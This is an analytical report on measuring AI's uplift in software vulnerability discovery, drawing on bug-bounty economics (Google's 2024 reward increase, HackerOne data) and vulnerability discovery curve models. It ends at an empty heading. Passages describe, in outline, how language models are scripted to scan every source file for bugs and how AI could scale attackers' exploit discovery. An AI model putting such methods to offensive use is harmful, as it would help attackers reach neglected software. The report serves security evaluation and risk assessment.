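# Measuring how much AI adds to bug finding when human search effort follows bounties and attention

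## What does it mean to say that AI improves bug finding, and compared with what?

A software vulnerability, or "bug" for short, is a flaw that an attacker could use, for instance to take over a computer or read private data. For decades, finding these flaws was slow work for skilled people, but AI systems now do a fast-growing share of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence that AI helps here particularly strong. For example, in the final of a contest for AI bug finders run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one system working on its own found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. The organisers could calculate that percentage because they knew how many bugs they had planted. Nobody knows how many bugs ordinary software contains, which is a large part of why AI bug finders are hard to judge.

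Several groups search the same code for bugs. Software vendors employ security teams, while academics, security firms and independent researchers examine other people's products. Attackers also search, but keep what they find to themselves. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) traced the finders of 177,104 vulnerabilities that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. Individual researchers accounted for 52.6%, outside organisations and projects for 16.5%, and the vendors' own teams for 4.0%. No source named a finder for the remaining 27.0%. The vendors' true share is probably higher, since they often list their own discoveries without crediting anyone.

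Many of the outsiders work for money from a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. A researcher reports the flaw privately, commonly gives the vendor a fixed period (often 90 days) to prepare a fix, and receives payment and public credit. An organisation authorised by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program assigns the flaw an identifier. On disclosure, the flaw gets a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue. A record therefore exists only if somebody found a flaw, confirmed it and decided to publish.

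People used automated tools to find bugs long before language models existed. Fuzzing, the best-known automated method, feeds a program many generated inputs and checks for failures. A language model can work from the code itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its model reads code much as a human researcher would, for example by studying past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody fixed. Bruce Schneier's security blog reproduced the passage in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026).

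### What a count leaves out

Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, endorsed a social media comment that 3% of all "critical" security bugs in recorded history had come to light in the previous month. If the figure is right, far more bugs are coming to light than before, but the reason is still an open question.

The number of bugs a search finds depends on how many the software contains, how much effort (skilled hours, machine time or money) goes in, and how good the searcher is. The total alone is therefore weak evidence of the searcher's skill. For example, 30 finds could come from an excellent searcher who spent a month on a well-maintained program with 40 bugs left, or from a mediocre one who spent an afternoon on a program with 3,000.

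The number of bugs left in software depends on prior search, meaning all the competent effort people put into finding its bugs before anyone tried the AI. Neglected code is code that has had little prior search for its size and exposure to attack. An AI system that finds thousands of bugs in neglected code may search better than people do, or it may simply be the first to search there.

### Scarce attention as a form of protection

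Thomas Ptacek, who spent fifteen years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities professionally, gives the reasoning behind the "first to look" explanation in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). He argues that researchers find vulnerabilities by following outside data through a program into whatever obscure component processes it, and seldom in the parts that deal with security, such as password storage. Following the data takes specialised knowledge that is otherwise useless. Top exploit developers, for example, could once explain in detail how font libraries lay out memory, simply because font code handles a lot of data from attackers.

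People put up with learning this because it let them break into browsers, which are valuable and prestigious targets. Few bother to learn the equivalent for a printer or a router. A criminal can collect a ransom after breaking in through one of those, but a reliable attack on Chrome is worth more, so the best people work on Chrome. Plenty of important software has therefore "never even seen a fuzzer", and what Ptacek calls "a scarcity of elite attention" has helped protect it, along with whatever engineering its makers put in.

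Language models reduce the human attention needed to search for bugs. Ptacek describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, searches a codebase. A short script gives the model the same brief instruction for each source file, then has the model check each resulting report. Ptacek puts the procedure's success rate at almost 100%. Carlini doesn't have to guess which files look promising, because trying all of them costs so little. Ptacek expects successful exploit developers to stop choosing targets carefully and to aim at everything.

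If human search effort follows bounties and attention, AI systems would find a great many bugs even if they were no better than a competent person. In an invented example, two programs each began with 100 bugs. Years of expert search have removed 90 from a browser, while occasional user complaints have removed 5 from printer software. A searcher who finds a fifth of the remaining bugs in each program would find 2 in the browser and 19 in the printer software. In practice the gap would probably be wider, because bugs that survive years of expert search tend to be harder to find.

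Manheim's *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* (2025) had already made much the same case, calling such targets "secure-by-apathy" because they were safe as long as attacking them cost more than it was worth. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) credits the computer scientist Adam Chlipala with the sharpest version of the argument, which is that most software was safe because experts spent their time where the market for unknown flaws paid, rather than on the rest of the world's code.

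This argument comes from people who know the trade, but none of them measured how attention is distributed across software, and it doesn't settle how good the models are. Ptacek thinks the models are extremely well suited to finding bugs, and reports that some researchers ran simple agent loops on software they had already searched and found severe bugs they had missed. Neglect is a poor explanation for those bugs, although a second pass by the same people might have caught some of them too. The ablest researcher Ptacek consulted was less enthusiastic. This person agreed that agents would find working attacks almost everywhere, but expected them to be variations on well-documented themes, and said that experts have never written down much of what they know.

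### Three baselines

Uplift is the difference between what searchers found with the AI and what they would have found without it. The figure can't be interpreted without stating what searchers would have had to work with in the absence of AI. Sistany recalls that Eric Rescorla raised the underlying worry in 2004, when he asked whether finding security holes is worthwhile at all, since finding one does less good than it seems to if someone else would have found it anyway.

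The status-quo baseline counts the bugs people would have found without the AI in the same period, given the incentives and attention that actually existed. If nobody was going to look at a piece of printer software, its baseline is close to zero. Comparing the AI's findings with this baseline shows how much the AI added under those conditions.

Measuring what AI adds to bug finding takes care because people react to the AI. In April 2026, under the name Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding vulnerabilities. Mosk estimates that an outside researcher who had worked only on those firms' code then reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities in it and about two and a half times as many in other vendors' code. Counting human finds after such a launch will therefore understate what people would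 have found in the firms' code without the AI, and overstate what they would have found elsewhere. Mosk's main comparison group is Chinese firms, which could not use the model but had other AI tools, so the estimates measure the effect of access to one model, not the effect of having AI rather than none.

The equal-effort baseline is what skilled people with ordinary tools would have found in the same targets with the same budget. For the printer software, that would mean paying people to search it as hard as the AI did. Anyone who claims that a model searches better than human researchers needs this comparison. This baseline is the harder one to observe because in most cases nobody commissioned the human search.

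A third baseline, the best-tools baseline, is what the same money would achieve if spent on the strongest non-AI methods. It suits a vendor deciding whether to buy AI search or more fuzzing. Some company safety rules make a similar comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a cyber threshold of "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" and faults the company for never specifying how much uplift counts as material.

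*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's security research team Project Zero, comes close to such a comparison. It compares Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, with Big Sleep, a bug-finding system that uses a language model. Both routinely check new code in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Groß counted their reports from April to September 2026 and found that which system led depended on how the reports were counted.

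| What Groß counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports filed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 37 | 45 |

The overlap in specific bugs was 25%. That method tends to miss overlap, and in dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%. On either figure, each tool found many bugs that the other missed. Groß could not compare cost per bug because neither system had been tuned for it. The budgets were therefore not equal, and the comparison only approximates the best-tools baseline. V8 is also among the least neglected software.

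Existing discovery methods still depend on human experts throughout, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026), so a budget for tools is partly a budget for people. Tools also struggle with logic bugs, in which a program breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave, for instance by skipping a permission check. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). The best-tools baseline for logic bugs may therefore stay near zero at any budget, and an AI system that easily beats it might still do worse than a good human reviewer.

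### Splitting the gain into attention and skill

The status-quo and equal-effort baselines both measure what human searchers find, but they assume different amounts of effort. An evaluator who has both can therefore divide the AI's total gain into the part that comes from more effort and the part that comes from using AI instead of people. In a hypothetical case, an AI system finds 40 bugs in a program, while people following their usual incentives found 1 over the same period. Skilled people with the AI's budget would have found 26. The total gain is 39 bugs, of which 25 come from more effort and 14 from using AI.

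- Total gain: 40 − 1 = 39
- Attention part: 26 − 1 = 25
- Skill part: 40 − 26 = 14

The attention part of the gain comes from searching there at all, which any competent searcher with the same budget could have done with the same result, while the skill part comes from finding more bugs at equal effort. A headline saying that the AI found forty times as many bugs as people did would be accurate, but at equal effort the ratio is about 1.5.

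The skill part can be negative. If people with the same budget would have found 50 bugs, the total gain would still be 39, with attention adding 49 and skill subtracting 10. The AI would have found many bugs despite being worse at the search than the available people, because those people were looking elsewhere.

The split between skill and attention depends on the unit of effort. If equal effort means equal money, an AI system can do well on the skill part just by being cheap, because the same sum buys few human hours. If it means equal hours of searching, the people get a far larger budget and find more, so the skill part shrinks. The split also depends on the order of subtraction. Suppose the AI would have found 3 bugs with the very small effort that people had actually spent on the program. Changing the searcher first and the effort second then attributes 2 bugs to skill and 37 to attention,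 and the total is still 39. Raising human effort first fits the practical question better, since AI systems do run on large budgets.

The 14 extra finds are a net difference, not 14 particular bugs. If 16 bugs would have turned up in both searches, the AI found 24 that people would have missed, and missed 10 that people would have found. A vendor choosing between AI and human search would want to know about those 10.

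### Why cheap search is a real capability

A risk assessment should count the 25 as well as the 14, even if the 25 reflect where people happened to have looked. An attacker who finds any of the 40 bugs first can use it, and attackers can also search cheaply with AI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for judging dangerous capabilities, counts a harm as "net new" if nobody could already cause it with existing tools and without frontier AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A model reaches the "High" threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of relevant vulnerabilities. Scarce expert hours are such a bottleneck. A model could therefore pass both tests without providing any insight that a good researcher lacks, which is why a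 risk assessor needs something like the status-quo baseline. The wording may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

An equal-effort baseline would hide how much AI helps people without security skills. Greg Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use. The search took six hours, according to Otto's *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026). A specialist might well have found the same flaw in six hours, in which case the skill part is zero, but Otto alone would presumably have found nothing. Schneier's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) describes this separation of ability from skill as the main change that AI brings to security, while acknowledging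 that skilled attackers still get more out of the same systems. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) advises planning for a near future in which attacks by states and criminal groups are limited by how much text they can put through models, and no longer by how many hackers they employ.

Equal effort also becomes unrealistic at scale, because people who could match the AI on any one program would have no way of matching it on 100,000. Suppose the human search in the worked example would take 200 hours, another invented figure. One such search is easy to commission, but searching 100,000 neglected programs would take 20 million hours, or roughly 11,000 people working full time for a year. Mosk counted only about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024, and the average researcher in the data earned a credit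 in only about 6% of months.

Human expertise in bug finding has always included persistence. Ptacek writes that most exploit development takes determination, luck and incentive as well as basic skill, rather than new science, and that over fifteen years the most consequential findings "tended to be the boring ones".

The attention part is a weaker guide to the future because it draws on a backlog of unfound bugs. Once someone has searched a neglected program thoroughly, the next search starts with fewer bugs to find, whereas a more skilful searcher keeps its advantage on future code. How quickly the backlog shrinks depends on how many bugs there are. If bugs are dense, as Rescorla suggested they might be, even thousands of repairs would remove only a small fraction of them.

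## How strongly does human bug hunting follow rewards and attention?

The argument from neglect assumes that people hunt for bugs where the money and prestige are. If so, a higher reward should draw searchers to neglected software, and an evaluator could estimate how many bugs people would have found there for a given reward. The elasticity of this response is the percentage change in bugs reported divided by the percentage change in the reward. Doubling the reward brings in 20% more bugs at an elasticity of 0.2 and 200% more at an elasticity of 2.

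How strongly bug hunters respond to rewards is hard to measure because companies often raise rewards when reports fall. In 2012 Google raised its rewards for Chrome bugs after a significant drop in outside reports (Chromium Blog, 2012). In 2014 it tripled the published maximum from $5,000 to $15,000, explaining that bugs had become harder still to find (Chromium Blog, 2014). Anyone who only compared rewards with reports over those years might conclude that higher rewards lead to fewer reports.

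### Google's 2024 increase

A later change at Google is a better test. In July 2024 the company raised rewards in its main bounty programme, which covers services such as Search and YouTube and had paid roughly the same since 2013. The maximum for the most sensitive targets, known as Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier did not change.

In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) analysed Google's internal records of 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They ended the sample there, before AI tools for bug hunting became popular. They excluded duplicates and reports from special grants or live events. They used the average amount Google paid as the price of a bug, not the published maximum.

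- Bugs per month: 35.38 before the increase and 48.33 after it, a rise of 36.57%
- Average payment per bug: $1,507.10 before and $4,174.79 after, a rise of 177.00%
- Elasticity: 36.57 ÷ 177.00, or about 0.21

Wang and colleagues report the elasticity as 0.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.088 to 0.451. Google was paying nearly three times as much per bug and receiving about a third more bugs. (The monthly averages imply about 927 bugs over the two years, slightly short of the stated 957.)

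The response varied greatly by type of bug. In the table below, tier describes the target and severity describes the attack. Google's reviewers label reports of exceptional quality "high merit".

| Bugs counted | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in bugs | Rise in average pay | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.38 | 48.33 | 37% | 177% | 0.206 (0.088 to 0.451) |
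| High or critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | 55% | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.50 | 4.67 | 211% | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 900% | about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that hunters had room to find more high-value bugs but may already have been finding most of the easy ones they could. However, severe bugs responded about as weakly as bugs in general, which fits that conclusion poorly. High merit also depends partly on the write-up, since Google adjusts its payments for report quality. Some of the rise in high-merit bugs may therefore reflect more careful reports of bugs that people would have found anyway.

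### Did the higher rewards cause the increase?

A before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the reward with the effects of everything else that changed over the same period. Wang and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measures the jump between them at the changeover. If nothing else changed abruptly that month, the jump is the effect of the reward. They estimated it at 10.08 bugs a month, with an interval from −8.01 to 28.16, so the data are compatible with a large increase, no change or a fall.

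Hard bugs can take months to find, so reports might rise only gradually even if hunters start searching more immediately. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues also used a regression kink design, which tests for a change in the slope of the trend instead of a jump. The estimated slope fell, but the interval (−30.07 to 7.99) again included zero. In a simpler check, the Chow test, two separate trend lines did fit the data better than one. This test can show that the trend changed in July 2024, but not why.

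The evidence for Tier 0 is stronger. The estimated jump was 2.34 bugs a month, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028). But this estimate rests on only 6 bugs in the 18 months before the increase (0.33 a month) and 20 in the six months after it (3.33 a month). If hunters had found 8 Tier 0 bugs before the increase instead of 6, at the same average pay, the elasticity would have been about 5. Google's published reward table also sorted targets under different headings before July 2024, so a change in labelling could account for part of the rise.

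Two other Google programmes serve as a comparison, one covering abuse of Google's services and the other open-source software. Neither changed its published rewards during the study. Together they received 367 bugs from 199 researchers, and their monthly count rose by 10.8%. If the main programme had grown at that rate, it would have received about 39 bugs a month, which leaves about 9 of the 13 extra bugs to attribute to the reward increase. Wang and colleagues also repeated the comparison as if each of the other two programmes in turn had received the increase. The gap between programmes widened only in the real case, but with only three programmes this is a visual check, not a formal test.

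The comparison also suggests that average pay depends on which bugs come in, as well as on what Google offers for each kind. Average pay in those two programmes rose by 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, although their published rewards had not changed. In the main programme, the influx of Tier 0 bugs would have raised the average even at the old rates. The 177% therefore probably overstates how much more Google paid for the same kind of bug, so the true elasticity is probably higher. With a hypothetical like-for-like increase of 100%, the elasticity would be 0.37.

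The overall increase is no longer statistically significant when Wang and colleagues leave out bugs in Google Cloud, though Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still rise significantly. This leaves 500 bugs from 266 researchers. Google gave Cloud its own programme, with similar rewards, in October 2024, and the main analysis counts the two programmes together. Publicity for the new programme may have produced much of the overall rise. Alternatively, a large grant that Google offered some of its best hunters in December 2024 may have drawn them away from ordinary bounties and hidden a real increase outside Cloud.

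Wang and colleagues found no major changes in competing programmes at other companies during the study. But Google runs a separate programme for Chrome, and it made major changes to that programme's reward structure and amounts on 28 August 2024, according to the programme's rules. If those changes drew hunters to Chrome, the measured response in the main programme is too small.

### Moved effort and new effort

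The mix of bugs is better evidence that hunters follow money than the total is. Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had reported to the programme before the reward increase, from newcomers. Veterans contributed significantly more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs after the increase. Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell from roughly 29% of all bugs to 14%, and from about 10 bugs a month to about 7. Veterans may already have been able to find Tier 0 bugs but had better uses for their time when rewards were lower.

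Newcomers account for a large part of the overall increase. The number arriving each month did not rise, but a small group of the later arrivals was unusually productive in its first six months. None of the most productive had come from another Google programme. They may have come from other companies' programmes, but Google's records cannot show whether they did.

Wang and colleagues suggest that two types of hunter explain the pattern. Incidental hunters come across bugs while using a product, or search for them as a hobby. They will report a bug if the reward is worth the effort of writing it up, and paying them more makes little difference. Professional hunters treat bounties as a major source of income and respond to changes in pay. Most hunters are incidental, which would explain why tripling the top reward did not attract many new people.

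Google's productive newcomers might otherwise have searched another company's software. If so, that company received fewer reports, and people overall may have found no more bugs than before. An elasticity measured in one programme can then greatly overstate how many more bugs people would find if every programme raised its rewards. Attention can also shift without any change in pay. By Mosk's estimates, this happened after Project Glasswing began.

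### Evidence from many companies

Google is unusually rich and famous, so its hunters may not be typical. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used more than 50,000 valid reports made between August 2014 and January 2020 on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounty programmes for companies of many sizes. They related the number of valid reports each programme received per month to the size of the bounty, the programme's age and the number of new programmes on the platform. They also allowed for the company's industry, revenue, number of Twitter followers and how quickly it fixed bugs.

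In Sridhar and Ng's main estimates, a 1% higher bounty goes with about 0.007 to 0.008 more valid reports a month. The median programme received four a month, so its elasticity is just under 0.2; they give it as between 0.1 and 0.2. In their equation, a 1% higher bounty adds the same number of reports however many a programme already receives, so the elasticity is lower in busier programmes. At 20 reports a month, it would be about 0.04.

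Sridhar and Ng's result is close to the overall figure for Google, but the agreement may be partly luck. They corrected statistically for the effect of reports on repair times and on the number of new programmes, but not for the effect of reports on the bounty itself. If companies pay more when fewer bugs are being found, as Google did with Chrome, the estimated elasticity is too low. They also had no data on bug severity, which they think makes their figure an underestimate. When they used the bounty in dollars instead of its logarithm and compared each programme only with itself over time, they could no longer distinguish the bounty's effect from zero.

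Sridhar and Ng infer that hunters work largely for reasons other than money, such as experience, reputation or altruism. But in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), hunters ranked money as the top benefit of bounties and reputation among the least important, although eight interviewees said that other motives mattered more to them.

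Hunters can care a lot about money even when the elasticity is low, because the elasticity combines how much more people search when rewards rise with how many more bugs the extra searching finds. If a 10% higher reward led to 10% more searching but only 2% more bugs, because the easy ones were gone, the elasticity would be 0.2 even though searching rose in proportion to the reward. An equal-effort baseline depends only on how many more bugs the extra searching finds, and neither study can isolate this because neither recorded how many hours people searched.

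Sridhar and Ng also found that programmes receive fewer valid reports as they age. A programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer reports a month than one at the 25th percentile, a large difference when the median is four. This estimate comes from comparing each programme with itself over time. Without that adjustment, it is about a sixth as large and not statistically significant. They attribute the decline to bugs becoming harder to find, but hunters leaving for newer programmes would produce the same pattern.

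Maillart and colleagues found in 2017 that new programmes reduced the number of reports to older ones among HackerOne's public programmes. Sridhar and Ng object that causation could run the other way, since companies may join the platform when they see existing programmes receiving many reports. But new programmes would then tend to arrive when reports were plentiful, which would hide a fall in reports to older programmes rather than create one.

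Sridhar and Ng, whose analysis also includes invitation-only programmes, found no significant effect of new programmes on old ones. Their simplest estimate is a loss of 0.038 reports a month for each new programme on the platform. After they corrected for feedback, the estimated loss grew to 0.067 but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Their results therefore don't rule out the effect that Maillart and colleagues reported.

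### What a payout measures

The average bounty is an unreliable measure of how much work it takes to find a bug. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, found that Chrome's programme had cost about $580,000 over three years and paid 501 bounties, while Firefox's had cost about $570,000 and paid 190. The average was therefore about $1,160 for Chrome and $3,000 for Firefox. This difference doesn't show that a bug in Firefox took two and a half times as much work to find, because Firefox paid a fixed amount, whereas Chrome usually paid little but offered the chance of a large reward.

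Vendors set rewards mainly by how much harm a bug could do. In Google's July 2024 table, a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the company's servers earns up to $101,010 in a Tier 0 application and between $1,337 and $5,000 in a low-priority one. The amount does not depend on how long the flaw took to find.

Payouts also don't reflect much of the search effort. Vendors generally pay only the first person to report a bug, so two people can spend weeks on the same flaw and one of them earns nothing. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (Zhou and Hui, 2026) models the search as a contest between the vendor and outside hackers. Each searcher's chance of finding the bug first is their effort divided by everyone's total effort plus a term for how hard the bug is to find. Another searcher therefore adds effort and lowers everyone else's chance of finding the bug first, but the vendor still pays at most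 one reward.

Many searches find nothing. Wang and colleagues report that the vast majority of new researchers in Google's programme never find a valid bug. Finifter and colleagues found that most people rewarded by Chrome or Firefox had received only one reward, and that bounty hunting typically paid less than a full-time job.

Payouts may be a poor guide to the cost of finding bugs. Hobbyists may put in far more time than their rewards justify, and the best hunters may earn far more than their time is worth. According to Sridhar and Ng, most hunters work part time and 27% are full-time students. If hunters cared only about money, payouts would be a rough guide to cost, because people would keep joining until the average reward only just covered the average search, including the failures.

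According to SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013), bounties could be up to 100 times as cost-effective as hiring staff. Any such saving goes to the vendor and comes partly from hunters who worked unpaid. Comparing an AI system's cost per bug with a bounty is also flawed, because the bounty leaves out this unpaid work.

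Even for the vendor, the average payout can understate the cost of an extra bug. Multiplying Google's monthly bugs by their average payment gives about $53,000 a month before the reward increase and $202,000 after it. If the increase brought in all of the roughly 13 extra bugs a month, each cost Google about $11,500, almost three times the average payment, because the higher rates also applied to bugs that people would have reported anyway. The $11,500 is only a rough estimate because the extra spending also bought a more valuable mix of bugs.

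Some bugs never reach a bounty programme because their finders can sell them elsewhere. Wang and colleagues say that brokers who deal in working attacks tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes, though only for a select set of bugs. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about two fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries. They suggest this may be because criminals can easily make money from flaws in financial systems, which gives hunters a reason not to report them, or because financial companies are better defended.

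Bounties also accounted for only 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's, according to Finifter and colleagues. A status-quo baseline built from bounty reports alone would be too low, and would make the AI's uplift look too large. Hunters may also choose different targets than attackers do. Atefi and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied Chromium and Firefox and recommended giving outside hunters more incentive to look for the types of vulnerability that attackers are likely to exploit.

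### From an elasticity to a count

An evaluator can use an elasticity to estimate how many bugs people would have found at a higher reward. The simplest formula is:

Bugs at the new reward = current bugs × (1 + elasticity × proportional rise in reward)

In an invented example, people report 20 bugs a month in a program that pays an average of $1,000 per bug. Doubling the payment is a 100% increase, so at Google's overall elasticity of 0.206, people would report 20 × (1 + 0.206), or about 24 bugs, with a confidence interval of 22 to 29. If an AI system found 60 bugs in the same program in a month, its uplift would be 40 bugs over what people found and about 36 over what they would have found at double the payment.

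This formula assumes that every extra dollar brings in the same number of bugs. An equally reasonable one assumes that every doubling of the reward multiplies the number of bugs by the same factor:

Bugs at the new reward = current bugs × (new reward ÷ old reward)^0.306

The exponent is 0.306 because that value reproduces Google's figures from before and after the increase. Both formulas therefore fit the Google data equally well, but their predictions diverge quickly at higher rewards.

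| Average payment (invented example) | Bugs a month if each dollar adds equally | Bugs a month if each doubling multiplies equally |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| $2,000 | 24 | 25 |
| $10,000 | 57 | 40 |
| $100,000 | 428 | 82 |

If an AI system found 200 bugs in this program in a month, an evaluator might ask what reward would have led people to find as many. The first formula gives about $45,000 a bug, and the second gives about $1.9 million. Google's data can't show which estimate is more accurate, because average pay there rose less than threefold.

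Both formulas also leave out the supply of bugs and of people. In Google's programme, Tier 0 and high-merit finds seemed to taper off in late 2025, which Wang and colleagues say could mean that the remaining bugs were harder to find. Skilled hunters are scarce too. According to a figure cited by Sridhar and Ng, the top 7% of hackers account for nearly 40% of valid reports, and HackerOne's chief executive told them that a hacker needs at least two or three years to earn a strong reputation. A six-month study is too short to show how many people would train for the work if high rewards lasted. Very high rewards might also attract security firms that now ignore bounties. The formulas' predictions could therefore be too high or too low.

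The calculation doesn't work at all for neglected code. If people currently report no bugs in a program, both formulas predict that they would report none at any reward. If the program has no bounty, the percentage increase in the reward is undefined because the starting reward is zero. Zhou and Hui note that more than 80% of the Forbes Global 500 had not adopted a bounty programme by 2021.

The published elasticities all come from software that already had a bounty programme, so hunters had usually had time to find the easiest bugs. A first serious reward for bugs in printer software could bring in far more reports than those elasticities imply, at least until hunters found the easy bugs there too.

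## Can past discovery curves predict what people would have found without AI?

An elasticity cannot give a baseline for a program that has no bounty, but many such programs have a public record of when people reported bugs. The simplest method is to fit a curve to the bugs found before AI, extend it, and count any later finds above the curve as uplift.

In an invented example, people found 40 bugs in a program in its first year and 30 in its second. An AI system joined the search in the third year, and the total that year was 50. If human finds had kept falling by a quarter each year, the expected number without AI would have been 22.5, so the uplift is 27.5. If human finds had matched the average of the first two years, people would have found 35, and the uplift is 15.

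A discovery curve that uses only bugs found before an AI launch is not distorted when researchers change targets afterward, as they did after Project Glasswing began. But the estimate of what people would have found without AI depends on the choice of curve.

### The Goel-Okumoto curve

Engineers use reliability growth models to describe how the count of discovered faults rises as people test and repair software. A vulnerability discovery model does the same for security flaws that people find after release. One of the simplest is the Goel-Okumoto model of 1979, which Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, applied to vulnerabilities. It makes these assumptions:

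- The software starts with a fixed number of bugs, N.
- In any short period, people are equally likely to find each remaining bug. The chance per unit of time, b, never changes.
- Each repair removes the bug and adds no new ones.
- Finds occur at random around the expected rate (a Poisson process).

If people have found y bugs by time t, then N − y remain, and the expected rate of discovery is b times that number:

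dy/dt = b(N − y)

The number remaining therefore shrinks in proportion to itself, which means that it decays exponentially from N. Subtracting it from N gives the number found:

y = N(1 − e^(−bt))

The curve rises steeply, then levels off at N. The number of remaining bugs halves every 0.693/b units of time. In the invented example, finds fell by a quarter in a year, so b is about 0.29 a year and the half-life is 2.4 years. The first year's 40 finds must be a quarter of N, so N is 160, and 90 bugs remain after two years.

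Small changes in the yearly counts can greatly change the estimate of N. If people had found 34 bugs in the second year instead of 30, a difference that could easily be chance, the estimate would be 267, with 193 bugs remaining. If they had found 40, the curve would be a straight line and the estimate would be infinite. The forecast for the third year is steadier, rising only from 22.5 to 28.9 when the second year's finds rise from 30 to 34. So an evaluator can have a usable forecast for next year without knowing even roughly how many bugs the software contains.

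### A curve that allows for attention

The Goel-Okumoto model treats every month of searching as equal. In 2005, Alhazmi and Malaiya, in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, argued that attention to an operating system rises as people adopt it and falls when a newer one replaces it. Their logistic model is:

dy/dt = Ay(B − y)

The factor B − y is the number of bugs still to find, as before. The factor y makes discovery speed up after a slow start, as a rough substitute for growing attention. Dividing both sides by y(B − y) and integrating shows that the logarithm of y/(B − y) rises in a straight line with slope AB. Solving for y gives an S-shaped curve:

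y = B/(BCe^(−ABt) + 1)

- B is the total that people will eventually find, since y approaches B as t grows.
- A sets the speed. Discovery peaks at AB²/4 bugs per unit of time, when people have found half of B.
- C sets the starting point. At t = 0 the curve equals B/(BC + 1), so a large C means a slow start.

For Windows 95, Alhazmi and Malaiya estimated A at 0.002, B at 49.15 and C at 1.41, with time in months. Discovery on that curve peaks at about 1.2 bugs a month, roughly three and a half years after release. People had reported 50 vulnerabilities by the time of the study, so the curve had levelled off.

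B estimates how many bugs people will eventually find, which may be far fewer than the software contains. Alhazmi and Malaiya attribute the levelling-off both to a shrinking supply of bugs and to fading interest, and the formula does not separate the two. If everyone lost interest in a program after 50 finds, B would be about 50 whether the program had 60 bugs or 5,000. This is acceptable for a status-quo baseline, because people would have lost interest without AI too, but it means B can't be used to estimate what people would have found at equal effort.

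The main alternatives have different long-run behaviour:

| Model | Bugs found by time t | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto, or Rescorla's exponential trend | N(1 − e^(−bt)) | Levels off at N |
| Alhazmi-Malaiya logistic | B/(BCe^(−ABt) + 1) | Slow start, then levels off at B |
| Rescorla's linear trend | Kt + St²/2 | Monthly finds rise or fall by a fixed amount |
| Anderson's thermodynamic model | (k/γ) ln(Ct) | Slows down but never stops |
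| Straight line | c + rt | Monthly finds never change |

Ross Anderson derived the thermodynamic model by analogy with physics, arguing that after t units of testing the failure rate is at most k/t. He treated this limit as the actual rate and added γ because ordinary users trigger fewer failures than dedicated testers.

Alhazmi and Malaiya tested their own logistic model, Anderson's model, both of Rescorla's trends and another logarithmic curve against the discovery records for Windows 95, Windows XP and Red Hat Linux 6.2. Anderson's model fitted none of the three records. Only the logistic model fitted all of them, mainly because the Windows 95 record was strongly S-shaped.

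The Windows XP results show that curves can fit the same past discoveries and still make very different predictions. People had reported 88 vulnerabilities in about 40 months, at a nearly steady pace. The logistic and exponential curves both passed the test of fit, but the logistic curve put the eventual total at 107.5 and the exponential at 5,629. Over the next year, the logistic curve implies about 12 more finds and the exponential about 23. If people and an AI system had together found 30 bugs that year, the estimated uplift from AI would be about 18 bugs using the logistic curve and about 7 using the exponential.

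The exponential model also gave a total of about 5,630 for the other two systems, which differ greatly in size and age. This suggests that the fitting procedure barely moved N from its starting value. When the record is nearly straight, the data determine only the product of N and b, which is the number of bugs per month, so a huge N with a tiny b fits as well as any other pair with the same product.

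### How well do the curves predict?

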